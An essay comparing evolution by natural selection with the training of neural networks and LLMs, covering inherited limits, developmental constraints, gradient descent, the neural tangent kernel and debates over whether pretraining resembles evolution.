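# Evolution, Training and the Limits of Minds: Whether Artificial Learners Inherit the Limits of Their Training Process

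## What it means to inherit a limit from evolution or from training

Natural selection shaped the human mind over millions of years. An artificial learner is a program that acquires its abilities from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. People shape it by choosing its objective, its training data, its architecture (the layout of the network that does the computing) and the order of its training stages. Biologists can trace some human weaknesses to natural selection. Cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers have asked whether training leaves similar weaknesses in machines, and whether those weaknesses last.

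McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, illustrate the idea with three facts about the human body. The mammalian body plan evolved for walking on four legs, so walking upright strains the human spine and makes lower back pain common. People crave fatty food because fat was a scarce and valuable source of calories for their ancestors, and the craving does harm now that such food is plentiful. Each human eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina, because there are no light-sensitive cells there.

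The human back causes problems because its task changed from four-legged to two-legged walking. The taste for fat causes problems because the environment changed. The blind spot is a flaw of architecture, so no such change is needed to explain it. McCoy and colleagues base these categories on the work of the psychologist John Anderson, who in 1990 described any cognitive system's problem in terms of its goal, its environment and its computational limits. They apply the same categories to the large language model (LLM), a type of neural network. Its first goal is to predict the next word, its environment is Internet text, and its architecture is the Transformer. It usually then goes through further training on feedback and tasks.

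McCoy and colleagues use the term "teleological approach" for predicting a system's strengths and weaknesses from the problem that shaped it. They give the example of Clark's nutcrackers, which bury thousands of seeds a year and must find them months later, and scrub jays, related birds that depend much less on buried seeds. One would expect the nutcrackers to have better spatial memory, and Balda and Kamil found in 1989 that they do.

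"Training process" here means everything that shapes an artificial learner: its objective, data, architecture and order of training stages. An inherited limit is a weakness explained by this process rather than by the difficulty of the task. No learner can forecast the weather in a given town a year ahead, so a machine's failure to do so is not an inherited limit. If a machine fails at a task that a differently trained machine of the same size does easily, the failure is more likely to be inherited.

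### Natural selection and the limits it leaves

Natural selection works without a plan. Offspring resemble their parents but are not identical to them, because mutation and sexual recombination vary the genes. Some variants survive and reproduce more often in their environment, so their genes become more common in the next generation. Over enough generations, small differences add up to new organs and new species. A selection pressure is whatever makes some variants more likely to persist than others. For machines, it is whatever makes some settings of a network more likely to survive training.

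The French geneticist François Jacob (1977) argued in *Evolution and Tinkering* that evolution is much more like tinkering than like engineering, to which it was often compared. An engineer foresees the product and has suitable materials and tools, while a tinkerer makes something workable out of whatever is at hand. Jacob gives the example of the lung, following an account by the biologist Ernst Mayr. Certain freshwater fish in stagnant pools swallowed air and absorbed oxygen through the wall of the oesophagus. A larger surface there gave an advantage, so pouches formed and eventually became lungs.

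His comparison of eyes is directly relevant to the blind spot. Vertebrates and octopuses both have lens eyes that work in almost the same way, but the light-sensitive cells point away from the light in vertebrates and toward it in molluscs such as the octopus. Neither lineage could start over with a new eye. Vertebrate nerve fibres run across the front of the retina, so they have to pass back through it somewhere, and the hole where they do is the blind spot. Octopus fibres leave from behind the retina, so they don't need a hole.

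Jacob's best-known example likened the human brain, with a recent neocortex for thought on top of old structures for emotion, to a jet engine on an old horse cart. The example relied on Paul MacLean's theory of the brain as a stack of newer layers over older ones, which comparative neuroscientists have since largely abandoned. According to *Comparison Between the Work of Synthetic Biologists and the Action of Evolution*, critics of intelligent design used the metaphor of tinkering to argue against it, and synthetic biologists used the metaphor to promote their projects. The argument about eyes and lungs does not depend on MacLean's theory or on these uses of the metaphor.

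Natural selection can only keep variants that arise, and development restricts which ones do. The classical definition of a developmental constraint, given by John Maynard Smith and colleagues in 1985, is a bias in which variant forms arise, or a limit on how far they vary, that comes from the structure or dynamics of the developing organism. Early stages of the embryo are especially resistant to change, probably because an early error disrupts everything that follows. In *Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?*, Salazar-Ciudad (2021) argues that the vocabulary of constraint and bias misdescribes what development does in evolution. This criticism of the concept does not dispute the observation that selection acts only on forms that organisms produce.

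Other traits are by-products. The dome of St Mark's Cathedral in Venice rests on rounded arches, and where two arches meet they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. The mosaics fit these spaces so well that a visitor might think the building was designed around them. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) used this example to criticize colleagues who split an organism into parts and explained every part as an optimal design. They argued that a trait's present use may reveal nothing about its origin. Even if blushing turned out to be an adaptation, for example, that would not explain why blood is red. Like McCoy and colleagues, they explained the human back by a body plan that largely evolved for four legs.

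Chance also eliminates beneficial mutations. According to a formula Gould and Lewontin cite, a new mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has a probability of only about 2*s* of establishing itself in the population. A mutation with a 1 percent advantage therefore disappears about 98 percent of the time, so one cannot assume that the right variant will eventually arise and spread.

Gould and Lewontin's attack met resistance, including Queller's (1995) *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox*, a critique of what he called a rhetorical programme. But one of their cases is a useful warning for anyone who explains a weakness by its origin. David Barash mounted a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs of mountain bluebirds, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards, at ten-day intervals. The returning males attacked the dummy less each time, and their aggression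 toward their mates fell almost to nothing. Barash concluded that males guard their paternity while it is still at risk. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might have recognised the same dummy, and that showing it for the first time after laying would have tested this. When Morton and colleagues repeated the work with eastern bluebirds, no male attacked his mate at any stage.

Explaining an LLM's errors by its training can go wrong in the same way. Testing such an explanation requires a comparison whose result would be different if the explanation were false.

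### Which limits invite a remedy

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) consider when medicine could hope to improve on a body that evolution has refined for so long. For any proposed improvement, they ask why humans have not already evolved it, a question that later gave *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) its title. If there is no good answer, they argue, one should suspect a hidden drawback. They recognise three categories of good answer.

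**Changed trade-offs.** The brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's mass and uses about 20 percent of its energy. When food was scarce, extra mental activity competed with the body's other needs. Calories are now cheap in rich countries, so the old compromise may no longer be the best one. The width of the birth canal also limited the size of a newborn's head, and caesarean section has partly removed that limit. The taste for fat is another example of a changed trade-off.

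**Value discordance** is the mismatch between what natural selection favours and what people want. Selection favours traits that lead to more descendants, including those of relatives, but people want other things as well. Contraception, for example, benefits people by their own standards even though it reduces reproduction. People also adapt quickly to good fortune and want more, which may have helped their ancestors compete but does little to make anyone content.

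Evolution cannot produce some traits at all. DNA codes for proteins that work in watery cells, so no animal will grow diamond tooth enamel. Evolution can also get stuck at a local optimum, a state that every small change makes worse even though some large change would make it better. Bostrom and Sandberg's example is the appendix. Removing it would probably have helped people in the wild, but a slightly smaller appendix becomes infected more easily, so selection cannot remove it gradually. The vertebrate retina is presumably stuck for the same reason, since an eye with its retina only partly turned round would see badly.

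Evolution can also lag because beneficial mutations take time to spread. A mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 percent takes about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from 0.01 percent of a population to half of it. With a 10 percent advantage, it takes 92 generations.

Value discordance has a counterpart in machines, since the objective that a developer trains on may differ from what users want. Evolutionary restrictions carry over less well, because a developer can discard a network and start over with another design, which no lineage of animals can do. Carlsmith (2021) writes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that humans will control many aspects of the processes that produce intelligent machines, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer the process that produced humans. He leaves open whether that control will be enough to get the results people want.

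### How an artificial learner acquires its abilities

A neural network is a long calculation whose adjustable numbers, called weights, determine which output follows from each input. Gradient descent finds good values for the weights by repeatedly changing each one a little in the direction that reduces the error.

In the smallest case, a model has a single weight, *w*, and predicts *y* as *w* times *x*. Suppose *w* starts at 1 and the only training example has *x* = 2 and *y* = 6. The prediction is 2, and the squared error (*wx* − *y*)² is 16. The slope of that error with respect to *w* is 2*x*(*wx* − *y*), which is −16, so raising *w* lowers the error. With a step size of 0.05, *w* rises by 0.8 to 1.8. The prediction is now 3.6 and the squared error is 5.76, and further steps bring *w* closer to 3. Training an LLM applies the same principle to billions of weights at once.

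Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of an LLM's training. The network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in existing text. Given "The kettle began to", it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the text continues with "boil", gradient descent adjusts the weights to make "boil" more probable in that context. The usual measure of error depends only on the probability the network gave to the actual token, not on whether the sentence is true. It is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 1.6 for a probability of 0.2 and about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9.

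Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model with rewards for outcomes instead of examples to imitate. A developer can have a model attempt the same programming problem sixteen times, run each program against a set of tests, and adjust the weights so that the steps in the successful attempts become more likely. Because the tests check only the result, a method that no programmer has written down gets the same reward as a familiar one if it passes them.

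McCoy and colleagues analyzed only next-word prediction. They knew that many LLMs later went through instruction tuning, which brings a model's answers closer to what people prefer, but they conjectured that next-word prediction shapes a model more because it lasts much longer. That was a reasonable starting point in 2023, though it is less convincing for a model that has spent a long time on reinforcement learning.

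Data alone never determine what a learner concludes. Suppose that the inputs 1, 2 and 3 go with the outputs 2, 4 and 6. The rules 2*x* and 2*x* + (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) both fit perfectly, but for the input 4 the first predicts 8 and the second predicts 14. A learner that can only fit straight lines will answer 8, and that preference comes from the learner, since the examples allow both rules. Inductive bias is anything other than the data that influences what a learner concludes, including the architecture, the starting weights and the details of gradient descent. It is the nearest thing in a machine to a developmental constraint, because it makes some outcomes more likely than others before the learner sees any data.

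### Ceiling, residual bias and path dependence

One kind of inherited limit is a **ceiling**, where the learner cannot do better than the source it learned from. If a network that learns chess only by predicting the moves of club players has a ceiling, its strength will level off at about club standard, and neither more games by the same players nor a larger network will raise it. But its strength will rise once it learns from masters' games or from winning and losing. Both the plateau and the later rise are needed as evidence, because a plateau alone could mean that the network has reached the limit of its architecture. None of the three human examples is a ceiling, because natural selection gives an organism nothing to copy. Much of what an LLM learns in pretraining, by contrast, comes from text that people wrote.

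**Residual bias** occurs when habits that suited the training task distort a learner's performance on a different one. The human taste for fat is a parallel. To detect such a bias in a machine, an experimenter needs two versions of a task that require the same steps and differ only in something that mattered to the training objective. For a next-word predictor, the obvious candidate is how common the text is, which McCoy and colleagues varied when they tested two LLMs on simple ciphers and other puzzles. If the versions are equally hard for a straightforward procedure and the machine does worse on the rarer one, its training is the likely reason.

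A machine that shows such a gap may still be capable of the rarer version. McCoy and colleagues say they claim only that some things are harder than others for LLMs, and they note that better prompting can raise accuracy substantially. Further training might close the gap altogether, in which case the bias would have been real but removable.

**Path dependence** means that the order or route of training leaves effects that the final objective and data do not explain. Gould and Lewontin describe a biological case in the West Indian land snail *Cerion*. Its populations on rocky, windy coasts almost always evolve white, thick, squat shells, but there are two routes to whiteness, two to thickness and three to squatness, and all twelve combinations occur in the Bahamas. The differences come from where each population started and what happened to it first, so they do not show that one combination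 is better than another.

One can test a machine for path dependence by training two copies of the same network on the same material in different orders, then putting both through the same final stage until neither improves. A lasting difference between them is evidence of path dependence only if it is larger than the difference between copies trained in the same order from different random starting weights. Otherwise, the difference could be due to chance.

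The same weakness may belong under two of these headings. The human back shows something like residual bias, since a body plan that suited one way of walking now serves another. It also shows path dependence, because a lineage that had always stood upright would presumably have a different spine. The distinction matters because more practice at the new task may cure a residual bias, while a path-dependent flaw may require starting again.

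### What "fundamentally different" can mean

The claim that machine intelligence will differ fundamentally from human cognition can mean several things. The mildest is that machines will have a different profile of abilities, with strengths and weaknesses opposite to people's. Well-chosen tests can establish this, but McCoy and colleagues warn that exams written for people, such as the SAT, a US college entrance test, tend to reveal what LLMs share with humans and miss weaknesses peculiar to LLMs. A different profile would still be a modest finding, because nutcrackers and scrub jays also have different profiles and few people would call their minds fundamentally different.

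A stronger claim concerns internal workings. Two systems can produce the same results by different mechanisms, much as vertebrate and octopus eyes form similar images with retinas that face opposite ways. Equal scores on a test therefore don't show that two systems work the same way. To find out, researchers must either examine the inside of the network or find a pattern of errors that only one of the candidate mechanisms would produce.

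The strongest claim is that machines have different limits which no further training removes. To support it, researchers would have to show that a weakness persists when they change the objective, the data and the order of training stages, which a single failure by one model cannot show. The more varied these changes, the stronger the evidence would be. McCoy and colleagues conclude that LLMs are a distinct type of system shaped by its own pressures, but their experiments compare performance across tasks and do not test whether the weaknesses are permanent.

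Permanent differences could also favour the machine. The brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, as Carlsmith notes, and its neurons fire at most hundreds of times a second. Schooling cannot change these limits, and an artificial system need not share them.

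## How natural selection and gradient descent differ as search processes, 1950 to 2026

Alan Turing (1950) compared machine learning to evolution before most of machine learning existed, in the essay that introduced the imitation game, in which a computer tries to pass for a person in written conversation. He thought that a machine would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage to play the game well, and that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty programmers could write the program by hand in fifty years if they discarded none of their work, so he wanted a quicker method.

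Turing's alternative was to program the mind of a child and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. Nobody would get the child machine right at the first attempt, so an experimenter would have to teach one version, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing compared this procedure to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes to it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection.

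Turing expected the experimenter to work faster than nature, because survival is a slow way to measure an advantage. The experimenter also does not have to rely on random mutations, since someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it.

In this scheme, evolution corresponds to the design of the child machine, not to its education. Many later writers draw the comparison differently. Engineers design an LLM's architecture and write its training program, and gradient descent then sets billions of weights. One can compare evolution with either the engineers' work or gradient descent, and much of the later disagreement stems from that choice.

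Turing also noticed that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of those signals. A child who had to discover the words of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Natural selection has much the same limit, since an animal's death does not reveal which of its genes was at fault.

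### Searching with and without a slope

A toy model made famous by the biologist Richard Dawkins shows what selection can do despite this handicap. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) describes it as a lock with 23 wheels, each showing a letter from A to Z, and a target phrase of 23 letters. Spinning all the wheels once a second would take about 10²⁵ years to produce the phrase. If each wheel stays in place once it shows the right letter, the wait falls to about ten minutes, even when the letters must be fixed one at a time from left to right.

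With an alphabet of *b* letters and a phrase of *L* letters, the random search takes *b* to the power *L* tries on average, while the ordered search takes about *L* times *b*. If the wheels can reach their correct letters in any order, the search takes about *b* × (ln *L* + 0.58) tries, which for this lock is 97, or a little over a minute and a half. These searches are faster than the random one because they keep partial successes, which a single lock can do as well as a population can.

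Gradient descent, like natural selection, keeps partial successes. But evolution has to produce a variant before selection can test it, so the wheels of the lock still spin blindly, whereas gradient descent calculates which way to turn each wheel. In the example of the single weight that started at 1, a search by variation would have had to try a slightly higher weight and a slightly lower one and compare the errors. The slope of −16 gave both the direction and the sensitivity of the error to the weight. For a network with a billion weights, backpropagation computes all billion slopes with roughly as much computation as a few ordinary runs of the network. Varying the weights one at a time would take a billion runs. A population of organisms tests many variants at once, but each organism's survival or death tests its whole genome rather than each gene separately.

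The gradient calculation works only where a small change in the weights makes a small change in some measure of error. Natural selection needs no such measure and can act on anything that affects reproduction. Reinforcement learning falls between the two. When a program either passes its tests or fails them, the result is a single bit of information, as in Turing's example of the poem, and the training method has to divide the credit or blame among all the steps that led to it.

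Both searches proceed by small changes, so both can get stuck at a local optimum. Both also break down if the changes are too large. With a step size of 0.3 instead of 0.05, the weight in the earlier example would jump from 1 to 5.8, and the squared error would rise from 16 to about 31. The lock model fails in a similar way when wheels that already show the right letter slip too often. Above a critical rate of slipping, which Arthur calls the error threshold, the search is effectively random.

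### Why some changes come more easily than others

In 1979 the evolutionary biologist Russell Lande applied an equation that shows how the available variation steers selection. It predicts how several traits change together in one generation:

Δ*z* = *Gβ*

Here Δ*z* lists the change in each trait's average. *β* lists the selection pressure on each trait, measured as the slope of fitness against that trait with the others held constant. *G* is a square table with the heritable variation in each trait on its diagonal and the covariation between pairs of traits in its other entries. Covariation is high when genes that increase one trait also increase the other.

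Steppan, Phillips and Houle (2002), in *Comparative quantitative genetics*, use the lengths of an animal's forelimbs and hind limbs as an example of traits that vary together. If each length has a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.9, then *G* = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]. When selection favours longer forelimbs and hind limbs, with a pressure of (1, 1), each length increases by 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. When equally strong selection favours longer forelimbs and shorter hind limbs, with a pressure of (1, −1), the forelimbs lengthen by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and the hind limbs shorten by 0.1, a response 19 times smaller.

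Covariation can even make a trait change in the opposite direction to the one selection favours. A pressure of (1, −0.5) favours longer forelimbs and, more weakly, shorter hind limbs. The equation gives a response of (0.55, 0.4), so the hind limbs get longer too.

Over many generations this can decide where a population ends up. Steppan and colleagues picture a landscape in which height stands for fitness, with a high peak near the population and a lower one further off. The population climbs the high peak if its traits vary independently, but if they covary strongly, it may instead move along the direction in which it varies most, cross a shallow saddle and climb the lower peak. A biologist who knew every selective force but not *G* could therefore predict the wrong outcome. A population that persistently lacks variation in some combination of traits cannot evolve in that direction at all.

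Neural networks have a counterpart to *G*. In 2018 Arthur Jacot and colleagues described the neural tangent kernel, a table that records how an adjustment for one training example changes the network's prediction for another. Suppose gradient descent nudges the weights to correct the prediction for one photograph. If the prediction for a second photograph depends on the same weights in a similar way, that prediction moves too. To calculate the kernel's entry for the pair, one multiplies the slopes of the two predictions with respect to each weight and adds up the products.

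If *K* is the kernel and *e* is the list of errors, then for small steps and a squared measure of error, the errors change at the rate −*Ke*. Some patterns of error, called eigenvectors of *K*, keep their proportions as they shrink. Each pattern shrinks at a rate equal to its eigenvalue *λ*, so after training time *t* a fraction exp(−*λt*) of that pattern remains.

If *K* has the same entries as *G* did, the kernel entry for two photographs is 0.9, which means the network barely distinguishes them. When both predictions are too low by the same amount, the eigenvalue is 1.9 and the error disappears quickly, but when one is too low and the other too high by that amount, the eigenvalue is 0.1 and the error disappears slowly.

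| Pattern | Response to selection, with the table as *G* | Training time until 1 percent of the error remains, with the table as *K* |
|---|---|---|
| Both in the same direction, (1, 1) | (1.9, 1.9) | 2.4 |
| In opposite directions, (1, −1) | (0.1, −0.1) | 46 |

The network takes 19 times as long to learn to tell the two photographs apart as it does to learn what they have in common. When the shared error has fallen to 1 percent of its starting value, 79 percent of the opposite error remains. The architecture and starting weights determine which patterns the network will learn first, so the kernel at the start of training is one form of inductive bias.

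The parallel between *G* and the network's kernel, *K*, fails in several places. *G* describes differences among the members of a population, whereas *K* comes from the architecture and current weights of a single network. *G* also acts on traits, while *K* acts on predictions. Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, so the changes are coupled only in the network's predictions. Chance also matters less for the network. A finite population loses most of its beneficial mutations before they can spread, while gradient descent can follow even a slight slope. The random choice of training examples still adds some noise.

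Both tables change over time. Steppan and colleagues report that *G* has diverged in laboratory populations under strong selection or random drift, and that most comparisons between species find significant differences. Populations of the same species usually appear to have similar *G* tables, but a reliable comparison often needs measurements from hundreds of families, so a small study can easily miss a difference. Results also depend on the method. Among species of leaf-eared mice, one method found no common structure in the tables of observed variation, while another put their average correlation at 0.93. The neural tangent kernel stays nearly constant only in extremely wide networks whose individual weights barely change. In ordinary networks it changes during training, so a network may learn a pattern slowly at first and faster later.

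A direction that gradient descent learns slowly is a limit only if training is too short. With an eigenvalue of 0.1, the error eventually approaches zero, but with an eigenvalue of exactly zero it never changes. A developer who finds such a weakness can train longer, add examples that bring out the neglected difference, or change the architecture, which also changes the kernel. An animal breeder who wants long forelimbs and short hind limbs can also keep selecting for them, but has to work with the variation in the herd or wait for new mutations.

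### How learning can guide evolution without being inherited

Evolution searches by changing genes over generations, and within that search each animal runs its own by learning during its life. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan showed in 1987, in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, that learning can speed up evolution even if offspring inherit nothing their parents learned.

Hinton and Nowlan simulated a population of 1,000 organisms. Each had 20 genes, and each gene controlled one possible connection in a small network. A gene could fix its connection as present or absent, or leave it open to learning. At the start, about half of the genes left their connections open, a quarter fixed them correctly and a quarter fixed them wrongly. Only one of the 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible settings was of any use, and a setting with 19 correct connections was worth no more than one with none. Without learning,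 evolution would have to find the right setting by luck, and mating would then break it up.

Each organism had 1,000 learning trials. On every trial it set its open connections at random, and it stopped if it found the right setting. Its fitness was 1 + 19*n*/1000, where *n* is the number of trials left. An organism that never succeeded scored 1, and one that was right from the start scored almost 20. Fitter organisms were more likely to become parents. Their offspring inherited a mixture of the parents' original genes, including the open ones, and had to learn the settings for their own open connections.

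An organism with even one wrongly fixed gene could never succeed. In the first generation the chance of having none was 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent, so only about three organisms in the population could succeed. An organism with no wrong genes and ten open connections had 1,024 combinations to search and a 62 percent chance of finding the right one in time. With five open connections, it had only 32 combinations, needed about 32 trials and scored about 19.4. Organisms that already had more correct settings in their genes therefore left more offspring. Learning let selection favor partly correct sets of genes, whereas without it only a fully correct set would have raised fitness.

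The wrong genes soon disappeared from the population and the right ones spread, but many connections stayed open because selection is weak once learning is quick. An organism with a single open connection finds the answer after two trials on average, so fixing that last gene improves its fitness by only about 0.1 percent.

Hinton and Nowlan chose a problem that suits their argument, with one correct combination of settings and no reward for coming close. The simulation shows that the mechanism can work, but not how often it has mattered in nature. What an organism learned affected which genes survived, but the learned settings were not inherited.

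### Whether pretraining can stand in for evolution

Animals are born with much that they did not have to learn. This head start is especially valuable when life is short, and in 2020 the psychologist Thomas Griffiths listed limited time as one of three limits that shape human intelligence. Several researchers have suggested that pretraining gives LLMs a head start, as evolution did for animals.

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, defended a version of this idea in an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He argued that a newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, too soon to have learned how by trial and error. Engineers do not know how to repeat the evolution that produced the zebra, but they can train a network to imitate documents from the Internet, which also gives reinforcement learning a starting point with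 a great deal built in. Karpathy called this pretraining "crappy evolution" and said its product is more like a ghost than an animal because it comes from imitating people.

Patel objected that evolution, unlike pretraining, passes on an algorithm for acquiring knowledge rather than the knowledge itself, because the genome is too small to hold much else.

The objection rests on the size of the human genome, which has about 3 billion letters. Each letter is one of four kinds and so carries 2 bits, for a total of 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, likewise puts the genome at less than one gigabyte, compared with more than 100 trillion synapses (connections between nerve cells) in the neocortex alone. Patel's figure of three gigabytes is the genome's size if each letter is stored as a whole byte, and using it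 doesn't change the conclusion.

In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador compared the genome's capacity with the information needed to specify the brain's wiring. If a connection can lead to any of 100 billion neurons, naming its target takes about 37 bits, so a list of 100 trillion connections would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. Zador called this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. Even at one bit per connection, the list would need more than 16,000 times the genome's capacity.

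These sums rule out a genome that lists the connections one by one, but not one that contains a short rule for generating them. Byrnes added a correction to his own post for this reason, noting that 100 trillion synapses in a perfectly regular grid would store no information. How much an adult brain stores is also uncertain. The estimates Turing knew ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, and he favoured the low end. If the brain stores 10¹⁰, the genome could hold more than half that amount. Byrnes still thinks people learn almost everything they know within their lifetimes, even on very conservative assumptions.

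Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested in 2024 how much ability can pass through such a bottleneck. They used a small network as an artificial genome. It took the labels of two neurons in a larger network and output the strength of the connection between them, so they did not have to store each of the larger network's weights. This method compressed several standard networks by several orders of magnitude. A network rebuilt from its artificial genome could perform almost as well before any further training as the fully trained original. On complex problems, the rebuilt networks also adapted better to new tasks.

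As the zebra suggests, a small genome can carry a great deal of competence if that competence is regular enough to compress. It cannot carry an arbitrary collection of facts. Pretraining has no comparable bottleneck, because gradient descent writes directly into the weights that the finished model will use. The 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, nearly 190 times the size of the genome. Those weights can hold the names of kings and the syntax of programming languages as readily as a general method of learning.

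Karpathy largely accepted Patel's point and spoke of a "miraculous compression" in the genome. But he argued that pretraining does two separate things. It gives the network knowledge, and it forms internal circuits that let the network learn from its input. When a user gives an LLM a few examples of an unfamiliar task, the model can often continue the pattern even though none of its weights change. Researchers call this in-context learning. It resembles learning within a lifetime, and pretraining produces the ability to do it much as evolution produces an animal's ability to learn.

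On this reading, pretraining replaces evolution as the source of the ability to learn, but it also adds many facts that evolution never supplied. Karpathy suspects that these facts do harm, because models rely on them and do poorly on tasks that differ from what is on the Internet. He would like to remove some of the knowledge and keep what he calls a cognitive core. Byrnes had described the underlying problem four years earlier. If developers reward a model for answering questions about a textbook, it can succeed either by learning from the book when it sees it or by having the contents already stored. The more it has stored, the less training pushes it to become better at learning. Animals avoid this conflict because their genomes are too small to hold the textbook's contents.

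If Karpathy is right, pretrained models have an inherited limit, heavy reliance on stored text, because they lack a bottleneck that animals have. His evidence in the interview was his own experience with such models. A proper test would compare networks that learn equally well but can store different amounts, and it is hard to vary storage without also changing how well a network learns.

### Why evolution may be a poor model of AI development

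Karpathy's comparison concerns one stage of training. Byrnes disputes a larger claim about how people will create artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the broad competence of a human mind. The claim has three parts: (1) people run an automated search, such as gradient descent, that finds a second algorithm; (2) the search does the real design work, so its programmers cannot say how the second algorithm works; and (3) the second algorithm is intelligent without further help from the search, just as a person can answer a hard question without waiting for more generations of evolution. Byrnes accepts that any two of these may hold, but he does not expect all three together.

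He prefers to compare the human genome to the program that engineers write for training a machine, learning within a lifetime to running that program, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained model. In this analogy, the engineers take the place of evolution. This is close to Turing's scheme, in which hereditary material corresponded to the structure of the child machine and the experimenter did the selecting.

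Byrnes argues partly from history. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds but did not breed flying machines over many generations. People also wrote the learning algorithms in common use. They designed all of the many components of AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, except perhaps for the values of some adjustable settings.

He explains this pattern by arguing that automated search works best for algorithms that take little computation to run but are too complicated for people to write. A program that recognises trucks in photographs meets both conditions because it runs in a fraction of a second and has to reflect countless details of how trucks look. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can occupy a supercomputer for weeks and rest on a few general principles that people can state. If each trial of a new learning algorithm takes months, because the machine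 has to build up its understanding of the world from nothing, a search on a human timescale can make only a few trials. Those trials provide perhaps dozens of bits of information, enough to adjust some settings but far too few to design a mind. The designer therefore faces the limit that Turing described for a pupil learning from rewards.

Byrnes's remaining argument is that a search limited to matrix multiplication can produce slow algorithms. If an algorithm needs to sort a list or look something up in memory, the search will build a clumsy imitation of that operation from matrix multiplications. A programmer who knew what the algorithm needed would use the fast operations already on the chip. Byrnes expects the imitation to be slower by orders of magnitude. The slowdown could be much smaller if engineers choose an architecture whose basic operations suit both the hardware and the task,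 and he gives no measurement that would establish its size.

In-context learning is the hardest case for Byrnes. Gradient descent produced it, no programmer designed it, and it works without changing the weights, so it appears to combine three features that he did not expect to see together. Byrnes conceded that GPT-3, a large OpenAI model of the time, was in a sense a learning algorithm. He denied that it was the right kind to reach AGI alone, because it could not keep expanding its knowledge indefinitely without further training. He expected this point to draw the most objections, and he left open how far in-context learning can go. In 2025 Patel said that models seem most intelligent to him when they notice a mistake and change course within a single context. Karpathy still listed their inability to retain what a user tells them among their main defects.

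Automated searches have also found useful pieces of learning algorithms. In the cases Byrnes discussed with his critics, people had written most of the surrounding program and chosen a family of candidates they already knew contained good ones, which fits his account. But a defender of the evolutionary comparison can answer that gradient descent determines which parts of a network handle vision and which handle language, and that evolution gave the brain this sort of structure. It is partly a matter of definition how much of the "real design work" lies in the training program and how much lies in the structure that training produces.

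Quintin Pope criticised another use of the analogy in 2023. Some writers on AI risk predict that the abilities of machines will increase suddenly, as human abilities did when people went from stone tools to spacecraft with little genetic change. Pope argued that the sudden increase in human abilities had a specific cause that AI training lacks.

In most animal species, nearly everything a generation learns is lost when it dies, and only a slight change in its genes remains. Humans began to pass on part of their learning through culture. Pope estimates the effect by assuming that a brain makes two learning updates a second over a 20-year generation, or about 1.2 billion in total, while evolution makes one. On these assumptions, knowledge accumulates about 100,000 times faster through culture than through genes, even if only one part in 10,000 of each generation's learning survives.

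For the same thing to happen in AI, developers would have to train a model through billions of steps, delete it, make one small change to the design and start again. They have no reason to do this. They put most of their computing power into one large training run, in which each step builds on the last. Pope doubts that all of OpenAI's experiments with the design of GPT-4 together used as much computation as the final run. OpenAI could predict some of that model's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. Developers do start each new model from random weights, but each generation uses so much more computation than the last that reusing earlier work would gain them comparatively little.

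The argument is strongest against predictions that rest on the human precedent alone. Pope thinks AI could still advance very fast, because AI systems may contribute to AI research or gather their own training data. He expects both processes to be more gradual than the human leap and thinks researchers can study them with experiments on existing systems. He applies similar reasoning to the separate question of what values machines acquire.

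One part of his description does have a counterpart in LLMs. What a model learns during a conversation is held in temporary storage and does not change its weights, so it normally disappears when the conversation ends, as an animal's learning disappears at death. Patel calculated that Llama 3's weights store about 0.07 bits per token of pretraining data, while its temporary storage grows by 320 kilobytes per token, about 35 million times as much. This ratio is a poor guide to how much useful learning is lost, because a large store may hold little information. A method for keeping that learning after the conversation could still produce a jump in ability, for a reason similar to the one Pope gives for culture. The size of the jump would depend on how much models learn in use that they had not already learned in training.

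### Training as a form of cumulative selection

Arthur takes the opposite approach to Byrnes and Pope and looks for a description general enough to cover both evolution and training. He calls this process cumulative selection and gives three conditions for it: the features of a system must vary randomly, some states must last longer than others, and a state must last about as long as the states shortly before it, so that the process can build on what it has. The process doesn't require reproduction or a population. The lock with 23 wheels meets these conditions, and natural selection is the special case in which organisms reproduce.

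Arthur then applies the conditions to stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of the method, which estimates the slope at each step from a random sample of the training data. The weights vary from step to step. As the network nears the optimum, the slopes become shallower and the weights change less, so good states last longer. The small step size keeps each state similar to the one before.

He himself raises the objection that the slope biases the variation, so the variation is not purely random. He answers that selective breeding also steers variation, and biologists still count it as a form of selection. He describes the application to neural networks as "included mostly to stimulate ideas".

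This answer does not fully meet the objection. The only randomness in stochastic gradient descent comes from the choice of training examples. A developer with enough computing power can remove it by calculating each slope from all of the data, and the network will still learn. Random variation is therefore useful but not necessary in training, whereas natural selection could not begin without it.

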